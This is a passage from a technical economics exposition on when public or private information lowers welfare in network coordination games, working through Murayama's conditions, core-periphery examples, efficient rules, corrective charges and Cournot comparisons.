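That is her gain from using the signal minus the harm from her neighbours' use of it. To get the change in the total payoff, add this up over all agents. The harm that Bob causes, c_B(c_B − 2), then appears once for every agent who wants to match him, multiplied by the strength of that agent's motive. These strengths add up to Bob's in-degree. Writing d_i^in for agent i's in-degree, the change in the total is therefore

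(1 − γ) Σ_i [c_i² − d_i^in c_i(c_i − 2)].

Rearranging the bracket gives Murayama's condition. The signal lowers the total payoff exactly when

Σ_i c_i((1 − d_i^in)c_i + 2d_i^in) < 0.

Each agent's term now compares her gain from using the signal with the loss her use of it causes to everyone who wants to match her. The table shows this comparison for the case with seven followers.

| | Gain from using the signal | In-degree | Harm to others | Net contribution |
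|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | 5.26 | 2.35 | 9.95 | −4.69 |
| **Carol** | 5.26 | 0.95 | 4.02 | +1.24 |
| **Seven followers together** | 3.04 | 0 | 0 | +3.04 |
| **Total** | | | | −0.41 |

Bob and Carol use the signal in the same way, and it takes them equally far from the state. Carol's contribution is positive because only Bob wants to match her. Bob gains from the signal too, but his contribution is negative only because eight people want to match him.

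An agent's term can be negative only if her in-degree is above one and her centrality is above

2d_i^in/(d_i^in − 1).

The total can fall only if at least one agent meets both requirements. With one follower, Bob's in-degree is 1.15, so his centrality would have to exceed 15.3 for his term to be negative, but it is 10.26. With two followers, the threshold drops to 7.7, so his term is negative, although the other agents' gains still outweigh it. With seven followers, the threshold is 3.5. However many people want to match him, the threshold never drops below two, the centrality at which the signal stops bringing an agent closer to the state.

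Having many followers therefore does no harm by itself. The leader in a leader-follower network has a centrality of one, so her term is 1 + d_i^in, and each additional follower makes her use of the signal more valuable. How far an agent overreacts to the signal depends on her centrality, and her in-degree determines how many others that overreaction harms.

### Networks where the total cannot fall

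In an undirected network, every agent's in-degree equals her out-degree, which is below one. Every term in the sum is then positive, so the signal always raises the total payoff, though individuals can still lose. In the previous section's example with mutual motives, Ann loses 0.08, but Bob and Carol together gain 2.56.

Nobody loses in a regular network, so the total cannot fall there, even though an agent's in-degree can be far above one. For example, if all seven newcomers raise their motive towards Bob to 0.95, the strength of the motive between Bob and Carol, then Bob's in-degree is 7.6 and his own term in the sum is strongly negative. But everyone then has the same centrality, so only the average in-degree matters for the sum. The average in-degree always equals the average out-degree, because every motive has one agent at each end. Here both are 0.95, and the signal raises the total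 by 11.1.

The result for undirected networks depends on agents wanting to match each other. Murayama noted in the 2020 paper that a public signal can lower the total payoff even on an undirected network if some agents strongly want to differ, because it makes their actions more alike. For example, suppose two people each have a motive of −0.9 towards the other, and the public signal is as precise as a private one. The public signal raises each person's expected loss from 0.10 to 0.27, although it brings both their actions closer to the state.

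### How large does the periphery have to be?

The same calculation covers any core-periphery network of the following kind. There are l core agents, each with out-degree β, and m peripheral agents, each with out-degree α. All coordination motives point towards core agents. Every core agent then has a centrality of 1/(1 − γβ), as Bob and Carol do, and every peripheral agent has Ann's centrality. Murayama shows that the total payoff falls exactly when

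m[(1 + γ(α − β))² − α(2γβ − 1)] + l[1 − β(2γβ − 1)] < 0.

The first bracket is proportional to the change in a peripheral agent's payoff, and the second to the change in a core agent's. The second is always positive, so the total can fall only if peripheral agents lose and there are enough of them per core agent. With the running example's motives and precision, there must be more than 3.003 peripheral agents per core agent, which means at least 61 for a core of twenty. This threshold is the same whether the peripheral agents all target one core agent or spread their motives over the whole core, because all core agents use the signal in the same way.

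The next table shows how the required number varies with the strength of the followers' motive, for a core of two with β = γ = 0.95.

| Follower's motive α | Change in each follower's payoff | Followers needed for the total to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 25 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 11 |
| 0.2 | −0.41 | 7 |
| 0.35 | −0.51 | 5 |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | 7 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 13 |

As the periphery grows relative to the core, the condition for the total payoff to fall approaches the condition for Ann's own loss. So however large the periphery is, the public signal cannot lower the total unless γ exceeds 0.81, the threshold from the previous section. Above that threshold, fewer followers are needed when the public signal is less precise. At α = 0.2, it takes eighteen followers to lower the total if private signals are 9 times as precise as the public one, and three if they are 99 times as precise. A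 less precise public signal also benefits the core less, so smaller losses among the followers are enough to outweigh the core's gain.

The total payoff can fall even when the periphery is a single Ann. Suppose α = 0.5 and β and γ are both 0.99. Ann then loses 5.43 and Bob and Carol gain 1.25 each, so the total falls by 2.93. The gains and losses are so uneven because payoffs cannot rise above zero. Without the signal, Bob's expected loss is 1 + β, so he can gain at most that much, which is less than 2. Ann's possible loss has no upper limit, because Bob's action can be arbitrarily far from the state if the public signal is imprecise enough and he and Carol are close enough.

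### Can stronger ties make the signal less valuable?

In a regular network with out-degree d, the signal raises each agent's payoff by

(1 − γ)(1 + d − 2γd²)/(1 − γd)².

Each agent's gain from the public signal always increases with d, the weight agents place on matching each other. At γ = 0.95, the gain is 0.05 when d is 0, 0.19 when d is 0.5, and 1.24 when d is 0.95. This suggests that public announcements are most useful in closely connected groups.

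Murayama shows that this pattern does not hold when ties are uneven. In the table below, nine people start without ties. Bob and Carol then form theirs, and the seven newcomers gradually strengthen their ties to Bob, with nobody's motive weakening at any point.

| Coordination motives | Change in the total payoff |
|---|---|
| None | +0.45 |
| Bob and Carol 0.95 towards each other | +2.82 |
| The same, newcomers 0.05 towards Bob | +1.77 |
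| The same, newcomers 0.2 towards Bob | −0.41 |
| The same, newcomers 0.35 towards Bob | −1.09 |
| The same, newcomers 0.5 towards Bob | −0.28 |
| The same, newcomers 0.8 towards Bob | +5.84 |
| The same, newcomers 0.95 towards Bob | +11.14 |

The tie between Bob and Carol makes the signal more valuable. The newcomers' ties then affect the newcomers as Ann's tie affected her in the previous section, and the signal lowers the total payoff when their motive is between about 0.16 and 0.52. The network in the last row is regular.

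Murayama proved that a signal can change from helpful to harmful in this way with any number of agents from three upwards, if private signals are precise enough. Whenever γ exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71, stronger ties can have the smaller effect of reducing the signal's value. This threshold comes from the case where a newcomer who cares only about the state acquires a very weak motive to coordinate with a core whose members care almost only about one another. The resulting change in the signal's value to her has the same sign as 1 − 2γ², which is negative above the threshold.

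A regulator cannot predict whether an announcement will help firms or dealers from the average strength of their dependence on one another alone. The newcomers' average motive is highest in the last row of the table, where the signal also helps most.

### Having a signal and improving it

An official who already publishes forecasts may want to know whether better ones would raise the total payoff. This is a separate question from whether the signal is better than none, as it was for Ann alone. The table shows the change in the total payoff, compared with no public signal, for Bob, Carol and seven followers with α = 0.2.

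| Private precision divided by public precision | Change in the total payoff |
|---|---|
| 99 | −1.25 |
| 49 | −1.48 |
| 19 | −0.41 |
| 9 | +1.89 |
| 1 | +8.89 |

The public signal lowers the total payoff when private signals are more than about 16 times as precise as it is. Making the public signal more precise lowers the total payoff only when this ratio is above about 52. In the running example the ratio is 19, so the group would be better off without the public signal, but if the signal exists, the group gains from making it more precise.

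The general condition for a harmful improvement uses the sum from the aggregate condition. Call it S(γ), so that the signal changes the total payoff by (1 − γ)S(γ), again in units of 1/τ_x. A more precise public signal lowers γ. That increases the factor 1 − γ, and it also changes S(γ), because all the centralities fall. Murayama finds that the combined effect is negative exactly when

S(γ) < (1 − γ)S′(γ),

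where S′(γ) is the slope of S with respect to γ. With seven followers and γ = 0.95, the left side is −8.2 and the right side is −56.8. S is negative, so the signal does harm, but it is not negative enough for an improvement to do harm too.

Murayama calls the marginal condition the more stringent of the two. This is true in core-periphery networks, where improving the public signal does harm only if the signal is already worse than none. In some other networks, an improvement can do harm even when the signal is much better than none. One example adds two people to the nine. They are unconnected to the nine and want to match each other with strength 0.999. When private signals are 99 times as precise as the public one, the public signal raises the total payoff of all eleven by 2.55. When they are only 49 times as precise, it raises the total by 2.42. The new pair gets almost all of its possible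 gain from even a very poor signal, so a better one adds little for them, while the followers' losses are still growing.

On undirected networks, improvements always help, as they do on regular ones. Murayama showed this in the 2020 paper, where agents start from a normal prior with mean zero. In equilibrium, the total payoff then equals

Σ_i (1 − d_i^in)E[a_i²]

minus a constant that does not depend on the signals. A more precise public signal raises E[a_i²], the mean square of an agent's action, for every agent, because better-informed agents move further from the prior mean. In an undirected network, all the weights 1 − d_i^in are positive, so the total has to rise. Elsewhere, an improvement can lower the total only through agents whose in-degree exceeds one.

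### Whom agents want to match, and how strongly

Ann differs from Bob in two ways. She cares less about matching, and she wants to match a different person. To find out whether either difference alone could make the signal harmful, Murayama gives them separate parameters:

u_i = −(1 − r_i)(a_i − θ)² − r_i Σ_j g_ij(a_i − a_j)².

Here r_i, between zero and one, is how strongly agent i wants to match others, and the weights g_ij describe whom she wants to match. If her g_ij add up to one, r_i is her out-degree and the game is the same as before.

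Murayama shows that when each agent's weights add up to one, differences in the strength of the agents' motives are not enough by themselves for a public signal to lower the total payoff, and neither are differences in whom the agents want to match. If all agents have the same strength r, the network is regular no matter whom they want to match. If the strengths differ but every agent spreads her motive evenly over all the others, an agent's in-degree is the average of the other agents' strengths. That average is below one, so every term in the aggregate condition is positive.

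The nine people illustrate both cases. With their actual motives, the signal lowers their total payoff by 0.41. If they wanted to match the same people, but all with strength 0.2, the signal would raise the total by 0.77. If they kept their different strengths but each spread theirs evenly over the other eight, the signal would raise the total by 1.21. Bob's in-degree would then be 0.29, and his centrality would be only 2.3 because most of the people he wanted to match would care little about matching anyone.

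This helps explain why earlier work on large populations did not find the effect. Models in which everyone cares about the population average rule out differences in whom agents want to match, so adding differences in how strongly they want to match would still not make the signal harmful under this payoff. Even both differences together do not guarantee harm. If a leader cares only about the state, the followers differ from the leader in both respects, yet everyone gains from the signal.

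Murayama also allows the weights g_ij to add up to something other than one, so that some agents have more at stake overall than others. Let K_i = 1 − r_i + r_i Σ_j g_ij be agent i's total weight on the state and on other agents. She behaves as if her motive towards j were r_i g_ij/K_i, and her centrality follows from these adjusted motives. The total payoff falls exactly when

Σ_i [K_i c_i² − h_i c_i(c_i − 2)] < 0,

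where h_i = Σ_j r_j g_ji takes the place of the in-degree. The logic is unchanged, but an agent's gain from using the signal now counts in proportion to her total stake, and so does the harm she causes to others with large stakes.

### Why disagreement between neighbours is costly

The public signal hurts followers partly by opening a gap between them and the people they want to match. Galeotti, Golub and colleagues (2021), in *Discord and Harmony in Networks*, studied how such gaps lower payoffs in a related game without signals. Each agent has a favourite action and wants to stay close to it and to her neighbours' actions. Everyone knows everyone's favourite. The network is undirected, and each agent's link weights add up to one. A planner can change people's favourite actions, and the question is which changes affect the total payoff most.

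A ring of eight people shows the main result. Half favour the action +1 and half favour −1, and each cares equally about playing her favourite action and matching her two neighbours. If the two kinds alternate around the ring, everyone disagrees with both neighbours. All eight compromise, playing +⅓ or −⅓, and each loses 0.44. If the two kinds form two blocks of four, only the people at the boundaries have a neighbour who disagrees with them. Actions then range from −0.86 to +0.86, so the group looks more divided, but the average loss is only 0.23.

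Galeotti and colleagues proved this pattern for every network of the kind they study, using the eigenvectors of the network's table of links. An adversary with a fixed amount of disagreement to distribute does the most damage by making neighbours disagree. A split between two regions with few links between them does the least. The adversary's choice also produces the least disagreement between two people picked at random, so a group's overall division poorly predicts its losses.

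An error in the public signal lowers payoffs by creating disagreement between Bob and his followers, because he responds to the signal much more strongly than they do. In a regular network, the same error shifts everyone's actions equally, so it creates no disagreement.

In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, moving everybody's favourite action by the same amount doesn't lower anyone's payoff, because all actions move with the favourites and nobody ends up further from her own. An error in a public signal, however, moves the actions but not the state. This lowers the payoffs of Bob and Carol, even though they stay close to each other, and of everyone who wants to match them.

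## Would the harm remain if agents used their information efficiently?

The harm would disappear if agents used their information efficiently, meaning that they followed the rules that maximize the total payoff when each agent still sees only her own two signals. They would then act as a team following its best joint rule, and extra information cannot hurt such a team. So when a public signal lowers the total payoff, the cause is the way agents use it. The standard of efficiency has to be stated because, as Jimenez-Martinez (2017) warns in *On Information Aggregation and Interim Efficiency in Networks*, almost any answer about the value of information is possible without a clear one.

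### The efficient rule as an equilibrium of another network

To find this rule, Murayama collects every part of the total payoff that depends on agent i's action:

−(1 − d_i)(a_i − θ)² − Σ_j g_ij(a_i − a_j)² − Σ_j g_ji(a_j − a_i)².

The first two parts are her own payoff. The third belongs to the people who want to match her, and she ignores it in equilibrium. The weights in all three parts add up to 1 + d_i^in, so the action that is best for the group is

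a_i = [(1 − d_i)E_i[θ] + Σ_j (g_ij + g_ji)E_i[a_j]]/(1 + d_i^in).

This has the same form as the best reply in the original game, but agent i's motive towards j is now

(g_ij + g_ji)/(1 + d_i^in).

The efficient rule is therefore the equilibrium of a game on an altered network, and each agent's efficient weight on the public signal is 1 − γ times her centrality in that network. Because the total payoff is smooth and concave, rules that satisfy this condition for every agent are also the best joint rule, by Radner's theorem.

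The numerator counts both sides of a tie. Bob does not want to match Ann, but in the altered network he has a motive towards her because the gap between them lowers her payoff. The denominator grows with the number of people who want to match Bob, so each tie gets a smaller share. With seven followers like Ann, Bob's motive towards Carol falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and he gains a motive of 0.06 towards each follower, or 0.42 in total.

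His motives now add up to 0.985, so he cares more about matching others than before. But much of that concern has moved from Carol, who follows the public signal closely, to people who stay near the state. Matching them keeps him nearer the state too.

### How far Bob should follow the signal

With one Ann, Murayama finds that Bob's centrality falls from 10.26 in the original network to 9.35 in the altered one. The paper gives no figures for seven followers, but the same formulas give Bob a centrality of 4.55. The next table shows the corresponding weights on the public signal, with α = 0.2 and β = γ = 0.95 as before.

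| | Equilibrium | Efficient, one follower | Efficient, seven followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | 51% | 47% | 23% |
| **Carol** | 51% | 48% | 26% |
| **Each follower** | 15% | 14% | 9% |

The number of people who follow Bob affects his efficient weight but not his equilibrium weight, and the gap between the two explains why the signal becomes harmful as the periphery grows. Changes in the total payoff are again relative to having no public signal, in units of 1/τ_x.

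| Followers | Bob's efficient weight | Change in total, equilibrium | Change in total, efficient use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | +2.47 | +2.62 |
| 1 | 47% | +2.06 | +2.09 |
| 7 | 23% | −0.41 | +1.92 |
| 20 | 16% | −5.77 | +2.97 |

Without followers, Bob and Carol should rely on the signal even more than they do. With just one follower, they should rely on it less, although the mistake lowers the group's total by only 0.02. With seven followers, the loss is 2.33. Nearly half of that loss comes from Bob's rule alone. If he cut his weight on the signal to 38% and nobody else changed anything, the signal would raise the total by 0.69.

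If Bob puts slightly more weight on the signal, a neighbour j who wants to match him gains when Bob's centrality is below 1 + γc_j and loses when it is above. In equilibrium, that threshold is 10.7 for Carol and 3.8 for Ann. Bob's centrality is 10.26, so Carol would like him to follow the signal slightly more closely and Ann would like him to follow it less closely.

In the 2020 paper, Murayama writes that Ann always gives the public signal too little weight, but the paper's own formula contradicts this. Nobody wants to match Ann, so her altered motive towards Bob is still 0.2, and her centrality is 1 + 0.19 times his in either network. She therefore relies on the signal too much whenever Bob does. With one Ann, her centrality is 2.95 in equilibrium and 2.78 under the efficient rule. She underuses the signal when Bob underuses it, which happens if her motive is below about 0.12 or above about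 0.77. In the first case she is too weakly tied to him to matter much, and in the second she follows the signal closely enough herself to gain when he follows it too.

Efficient use protects the total, not each person. A single Ann still loses 0.30 from the signal, compared with 0.41 in equilibrium, because Bob and Carol's gains outweigh her loss. With seven followers, nobody loses:

| | Equilibrium | Efficient use |
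|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | +1.24 | +0.76 |
| **Carol** | +1.24 | +0.75 |
| **Each follower** | −0.41 | +0.06 |

Bob and Carol do worse under the efficient rule than in equilibrium, though, so they would not adopt it on their own. The followers could compensate them, because the followers gain 3.29 in total from the change, while Bob and Carol together lose 0.96. Covering that loss would take about 0.14 from each follower.

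### Networks where agents rely on the signal too little

Overuse requires unequal out-degrees. In the altered network, agent i's out-degree is

1 − (1 − d_i)/(1 + d_i^in),

which is never below d_i. If all agents start with the same out-degree d, everyone's out-degree in the altered network is therefore at least d, and so everyone's centrality is at least as high as before. Agents on a regular network never give the public signal too much weight.

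Agents also underuse the signal on undirected networks, even if their out-degrees differ. Each altered motive is then 2g_ij/(1 + d_i), which is larger than g_ij because d_i is below one. This strengthens every chain of motives and so raises centralities.

Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, provides another way to see this. A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever she alone changes her action. If a game has one, each player behaves as if the potential were her payoff, so the players act like a team that maximizes it. Ui shows that a game with quadratic payoffs has a potential exactly when each player's action affects the other's incentives equally in both directions. In the coordination game, this means that g_ij = g_ji. The potential, apart from terms that no action affects, is then

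−Σ_i (1 − d_i)(a_i − θ)² − Σ_pairs g_ij(a_i − a_j)².

The total payoff is the same as the potential, except that it counts the gap between two people twice instead of once, because both suffer from it. Agents on an undirected network therefore solve a team problem in which mismatches matter half as much as they should, and they make too little use of the one signal that would help them coordinate.

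Unequal motives can still fit this scheme if rescaling the payoffs makes the motives equal. For example, a game between two people with motives of 0.2 and 0.8 towards each other has a weighted potential, meaning that each player's payoff changes by a fixed multiple of the change in the potential. But Ann has a motive of 0.2 towards someone whose motive towards her is zero, and no rescaling can make those equal. Her game therefore has no weighted potential, and its equilibrium need not solve any team problem.

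More information can reduce welfare even in a game with a potential. It can never lower the potential itself, but the potential leaves out any effects people have on one another that don't influence anyone's choice. Ui studies a family of two-player games that all have the same potential, and hence the same behaviour, but differ in these side effects. In some, the players' total payoff is highest when both know the state exactly, and in others it is lowest. Crémer's result that a team should share knowledge when its members' actions are complements holds in the first group and reverses in the second.

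On undirected networks with positive motives, the side effects are harmless and the total payoff rises with information, which follows from the earlier aggregate condition. Murayama considered a more general conjecture, that better public information helps whenever every altered motive is at least as strong as the original, but found it hard to prove because some agents may still have in-degrees above one.

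The loss from underuse is limited. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012) studies a related game in which people have fixed private opinions and choose what to say in public, trying to stay close to both their own opinions and what their neighbours say. Take three people in a row with private opinions 0, ½ and 1. In equilibrium the two at the ends say ¼ and ¾, for a total loss of 3/8. If they said ⅓ and ⅔ instead, the total loss would be 1/3, the minimum. The equilibrium loss is 9/8 of that minimum, and the paper proves that this ratio is the highest possible on any undirected network.

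The same limit applies to the coordination game on undirected networks. A change of variables splits the problem into separate parts. In each part, people minimize (z − s)² + λz² when they should minimize (z − s)² + 2λz². The loss is largest relative to the minimum when λ = 1. People then choose z = s/2 and lose ¾s², which is 12.5% more than the ⅔s² they would lose at the best choice, z = s/3. With only Bob and Carol, the equilibrium loss is about 12% above the minimum, close to the limit.

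Neither game has such a limit on directed networks. With seven followers, the equilibrium loss is 22% above the minimum, and it can be many times the minimum if the core is tight enough and the signal imprecise enough. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) reports that the only earlier bound for opinion games on directed networks applied to networks where everyone's in-degree equals her out-degree. In the coordination game, every in-degree on such a network is below one, so a public signal cannot lower the total payoff.

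### Could payments correct the overuse?

A planner cannot simply order Bob to put 23% of the weight on the public signal, because nobody else can see how he arrived at his action. Angeletos and Pavan (2008), in *Policy with Dispersed Information*, show how taxes can influence agents' use of signals that the government does not observe. The government announces in advance that the tax rate on each agent's action will depend on the state and on the average action, both of which it observes later.

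If the tax rate rises with the state, agents respond less to every signal. If the rate rises with the average action, they reduce their response most to signals whose errors they share, because a shared error raises the average action and therefore the tax rate. A government can therefore make the rate rise with the average action and fall with the state, so that agents respond less to common errors but just as much to the state. Once the tax schedule makes agents use information efficiently, any further information raises welfare. This method also works if the government measures actions and the state with some error.

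Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2025), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, find a similar role for aggregate quantities in financial markets where traders also choose how much information to collect. Taxes based only on the asset's price and a trader's own volume generally cannot make both information collection and trading efficient, but taxes that also depend on aggregate volume can.

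In Angeletos and Pavan's model, the same schedule works for every agent because they share one payoff function, but on a network the correction has to differ from agent to agent. Suppose agent i pays t_i(a_i − θ)² once the state is known, and gets the expected amount back as a fixed sum so that only her incentives change. This divides each of her coordination motives g_ij by 1 + t_i. With seven followers, the efficient rule requires a t_i of 0.33 for Bob, zero for the followers, and −0.025 for Carol, who receives a subsidy because she should follow the signal slightly more closely than she would choose to. Charging Bob alone achieves almost the same total welfare.

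The planner has to know the whole network and how precise the signals are to set these charges. If the public signal were as precise as a private one, Bob's charge would be only 0.14. The state also has to become observable eventually, which is plausible for the value of a security that pays out at a known date, but less so for economy-wide demand.

A different charge avoids the last two requirements. Bob pays 0.2(a_A − a_B)² for each follower, and in general every agent pays for the losses that others suffer from failing to match her. Each agent's payoff then includes every part of the total that depends on her action, so the efficient rule is an equilibrium at any level of precision, and the planner needs to observe only actions. But the planner still has to know the strength of each motive, and followers would have a reason to exaggerate theirs if asked, since that would pull Bob closer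 to them. The payments also can't go to the followers in proportion to their losses, because fully compensated followers would stop trying to match Bob.

A crude correction can work well when the planner knows only the general shape of the network, but only if the planner knows that a large periphery exists. With seven followers, charging all nine people the same 0.15 for squared distance from the state changes the signal's effect on the total from −0.41 to +1.87, close to the best possible 1.92. The same charge on Bob and Carol alone would cut their gain from the signal from 2.47 to 1.50, because they already rely on it too little. Murayama doubts that finely targeted measures are feasible in decentralized markets, and so concentrates on whether to release the signal at all.

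## Can private information do harm too?

Private signals can also lower an agent's payoff, and on some networks they lower the total payoff. They hurt agents who care much more about matching than the people they want to match do, whereas a public signal hurts agents like Ann, who care much less. Murayama showed this in an appendix to the 2020 paper.

### When the leader learns something

Suppose Carol has left. Bob then cares only about the state, and Ann still wants to match him, now with strength w. The two form a leader-follower network. The public signal has precision 1, and nobody has a private signal yet.

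Both play y, so their actions never differ, and Ann loses only from the error in the public signal. Her payoff is −(1 − w), which is −0.20 if w = 0.8.

Now Ann and Bob each get a private signal. Bob plays his best estimate of the state, which puts weight γ on his private signal. Ann cannot see that signal, so she can no longer predict his action exactly. Her weight on her own private signal is γ(1 − w + γw), which is less than Bob's because she also wants to stay near the public signal that Bob uses. The table shows the results for w = 0.8.

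| Private precision τ_x | Bob's weight on his private signal | Ann's weight on hers | Mean squared gap between them | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no private signals) | – | – | 0 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2% | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 16% | 0.30 | −0.39 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.38 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 67% | 49% | 0.37 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 83% | 72% | 0.26 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
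| 10 | 91% | 84% | 0.16 | −0.15 | −0.09 |

At τ_x = 1, Ann's payoff is less than half as good as before, although her action is closer to the state. Her mean squared distance from the state falls from 1 to 0.58, but that distance has only a fifth of the weight in her payoff. The rest of the weight is on the gap between her action and Bob's, which used to be zero.

Ann loses because Bob acts on an error in his signal that she does not share. Separate errors hurt people who need to match, as they did the team of two. If Bob alone received a signal, her payoff would fall from −0.20 to −0.60. If she alone received one, it would rise slightly, to −0.18. If both of them saw the same extra signal, also with a precision of 1, it would rise to −0.10.

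Ann loses most when private and public signals are about equally precise. Beyond that point, making private signals more precise helps her, because two people who both know the state well will choose similar actions. But she does not get back to −0.20 until private signals are 6.6 times as precise as the public one.

Murayama gives the example of two users of a product, one of whom cares about its quality while the other only wants to use what the first one uses. Without private information, the second user loses nothing, since both rely on the same public reviews and make the same choice. If the first user acts on private information, that can only make their choices differ.

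### The condition for a loss

A short argument gives the condition for any network and any level of precision. Let p_i = 1 − b_i be agent i's weight on her private signal. Her action is then

a_i = y + p_i(x_i − y),

so her private signal moves her away from y by p_i(x_i − y). The mean square of this move is

M_i = p_i²(1/τ_x + 1/τ_y).

Suppose first that she ignores her private signal and keeps playing y while the others use theirs. She stays as far from the state as before, but each neighbour j has moved away from her, which costs her g_ij M_j. Now let her respond. The weights in her payoff add up to one, so switching from any action to her best one reduces her expected loss by the squared distance between the two. On average, that is M_i. Private signals therefore change her payoff by M_i − Σ_j g_ij M_j, and she loses exactly when

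(1 − b_i)² < Σ_j g_ij(1 − b_j)².

For Ann at τ_x = 1 and w = 0.8, the left side is 0.3² = 0.09 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20. Multiplying the difference of 0.11 by 1/τ_x + 1/τ_y = 2 gives her a loss of 0.22.

If private signals are very imprecise, γ is close to zero and long chains of motives hardly count. An agent's weight on her private signal is then about γ(1 − d_i), so only her own out-degree matters, and the condition becomes

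(1 − d_i)² < Σ_j g_ij(1 − d_j)².

This is Murayama's condition for a small improvement in poor private signals to hurt agent i. For Ann it reads (1 − w)² < w, or

w² − 3w + 1 < 0,

which holds when w is above (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. If her motive is weaker than that, she gains more from knowing the state better than she loses from Bob's independence.

With more precise private signals, the condition for Ann to be worse off than without them becomes

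τ_x/τ_y < w/(1 − √w) − 1.

The limit is 0.71 at w = 0.5, 6.6 at w = 0.8 and 36.5 at w = 0.95. A follower who cares almost entirely about matching can therefore lose even when private signals are far better than the public one.

Private information never hurts everyone, because the least central agent in a network always gains from it. She puts at least as much weight on her private signal as any neighbour puts on his, and her out-degree is below one. On a regular network, all agents use their private signals in the same way, and everyone gains.

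Nobody loses from private signals in the full running example either. With Carol included again, α = 0.2, β = 0.95, τ_x = 19 and τ_y = 1, adding private signals to the public one raises Ann's payoff by 0.72. Bob and Carol gain only 0.01 each because they care mostly about matching each other, and the public signal alone already lets them do that perfectly.

### When private signals lower the total

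Adding up the changes over all agents gives the change in the total payoff:

Σ_i (1 − d_i^in)M_i.

When an agent moves away from the public signal, she gains, but everyone who wants to match her loses in proportion to the strength of that motive. Total welfare can fall only if some agent's in-degree, the sum of others' motives to match that agent, is above one. If Ann is the only one who wants to match Bob, his in-degree is w, which is below one, so his gain always outweighs her loss.

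Two followers are enough to change this. Suppose that Ann and a second newcomer both want to match Bob with strength w, which gives him an in-degree of 2w. When private signals are very imprecise, the sum has the same sign as

(1 − 2w) + 2(1 − w)² = 3 − 6w + 2w²,

which is negative when w is above 0.63. The threshold falls to 0.54 with three followers and 0.43 with ten, and it approaches Ann's own threshold of 0.38 as more arrive. (The 2020 paper prints the condition for the total with 1 − d_i² where (1 − d_i)² belongs, which would put the threshold for two followers at 0.82. Adding up the paper's own condition for individuals gives 0.63.)

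With two followers, private signals reduce total welfare only slightly. At w = 0.8 and τ_x = 0.3, they lower it from −1.40 to −1.47, and it returns to −1.40 once τ_x reaches 0.77. With ten followers and τ_x = 1, they lower it from −3.0 to −4.7.

As with the public signal, the fall comes from how agents use their information. At τ_x = 0.3, Bob puts 23% of the weight on his private signal. Under the efficient rule he would put only 10% on it, to stay predictable for his followers, and private signals would raise the total to −1.28. Bob therefore follows the public signal less closely than he should, whereas in the core-periphery network he followed it too closely.

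### How the two kinds of harm compare

| | Public signal | Private signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can lose** | Agents less central than someone they want to match | Agents more central than someone they want to match |
| **Who always gains** | The most central agent | The least central agent |
| **When the harm occurs** | Private signals are precise relative to the public one | Private signals are imprecise relative to the public one |
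| **What hurts the loser** | Neighbours follow the public signal away from the state | Neighbours follow their own signals away from the public one |
| **Whose behaviour can lower the total** | Agents with high in-degree and high centrality | Agents with high in-degree and low centrality |

A public signal does harm only when players overreact to it, which cannot happen in a leader-follower network. Private signals can do harm without any overreaction. Bob plays his best estimate of the state, and this can hurt another player even if the only coordination motive in the network is that player's wish to match Bob's action.

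With private signals, an in-degree above one is enough to make an agent's term in the sum negative, but Murayama's condition for the public signal also requires high centrality. Public and private signals can therefore lower the total on quite different networks. The public signal lowered the total in the example with Bob, Carol and seven followers. Private signals raise it there, because the followers rely on them heavily and nobody wants to match the followers.

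When coordination motives are mutual, as on an undirected network, every in-degree is below one, so neither harm to total welfare can occur. More precise private signals also raise every M_i, so they always increase total welfare on such a network, as Murayama states.

Private signals can still harm individual agents. In the undirected network from the first section, mutual motives of 0.4 join one agent in the middle to two at the ends. At τ_x = τ_y = 1, private signals raise each end agent's payoff from −0.60 to −0.40 but lower the middle agent's from −0.20 to −0.28. The middle agent has the highest out-degree, 0.8, and both her neighbours respond to their private signals more than she does. The public signal cannot hurt her, because she is the most central of the three.

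### Private information among competing firms

Private information can also reduce payoffs among identical agents if they want to differ from one another. The standard case is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on total output. When demand is strong, a firm wants to produce more, but by less if its rivals are also expanding.

For n firms that sell the same product at a constant unit cost, where n is at least four, Ui and Yoshizawa found that better private signals lower total profits when

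τ_x > 2(τ_y + τ_θ)/(n − 3),

where τ_θ is the precision of the firms' common prior about demand. Four firms lose from better private signals once these are more than twice as precise as everything the firms know in common, and eleven firms once they are more than a quarter as precise.

Suppose there are eleven firms and no public signal. The formulas imply that private signals a quarter as precise as the prior are worth 80% more to each firm than having all eleven know demand exactly. When every firm knows demand is strong, they all produce more, which pushes the price down. Noisy private signals make the firms' outputs less alike, so a firm that correctly reads strong demand meets less competition when it expands.

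Ann suffers while private signals are poor and recovers as they improve, whereas the firms suffer once private signals are already good. Ann always benefits from a better public signal, but in the firms' market better public information does harm whenever better private information does. The firms also all lose together, while Bob gains when Ann loses.

Firms that set prices can resemble Ann more closely. In one of Ui and Yoshizawa's examples, many firms sell similar products, costs rise steeply with output, and each firm's sales depend strongly on the others' prices. More precise private signals lower total profits only while those signals are less than an eighth as precise as the firms' common information. The firms want to match each other's prices, and the first private information they receive mainly makes their prices differ.

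In the market where firms choose quantities, the harm disappears once consumers' gains count as well. Vives (1988), in *Aggregation of Information in Large Cournot Markets*, found that a perfectly competitive market uses dispersed information efficiently, though it generally does worse than it would if everyone's information were pooled. More private information therefore cannot reduce the sum of profits and consumers' gains in such a market, for the same reason that it cannot hurt a team that follows its best joint rule.

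Myatt and Wallace (2015), in *Cournot competition and the social value of information*, separated these interests in a market with similar but not identical products. Signals in their model range from nearly private to nearly public. Firms respond too strongly to information and rely too much on the more public signals from the industry's point of view, but respond too weakly and rely too much on the more private ones from the consumers' point of view. When both sides count, firms should respond more strongly overall but shift weight from public signals to private ones. Bob, with his two followers, should instead shift weight from private signals to public ones, because his followers need to predict what he will do.

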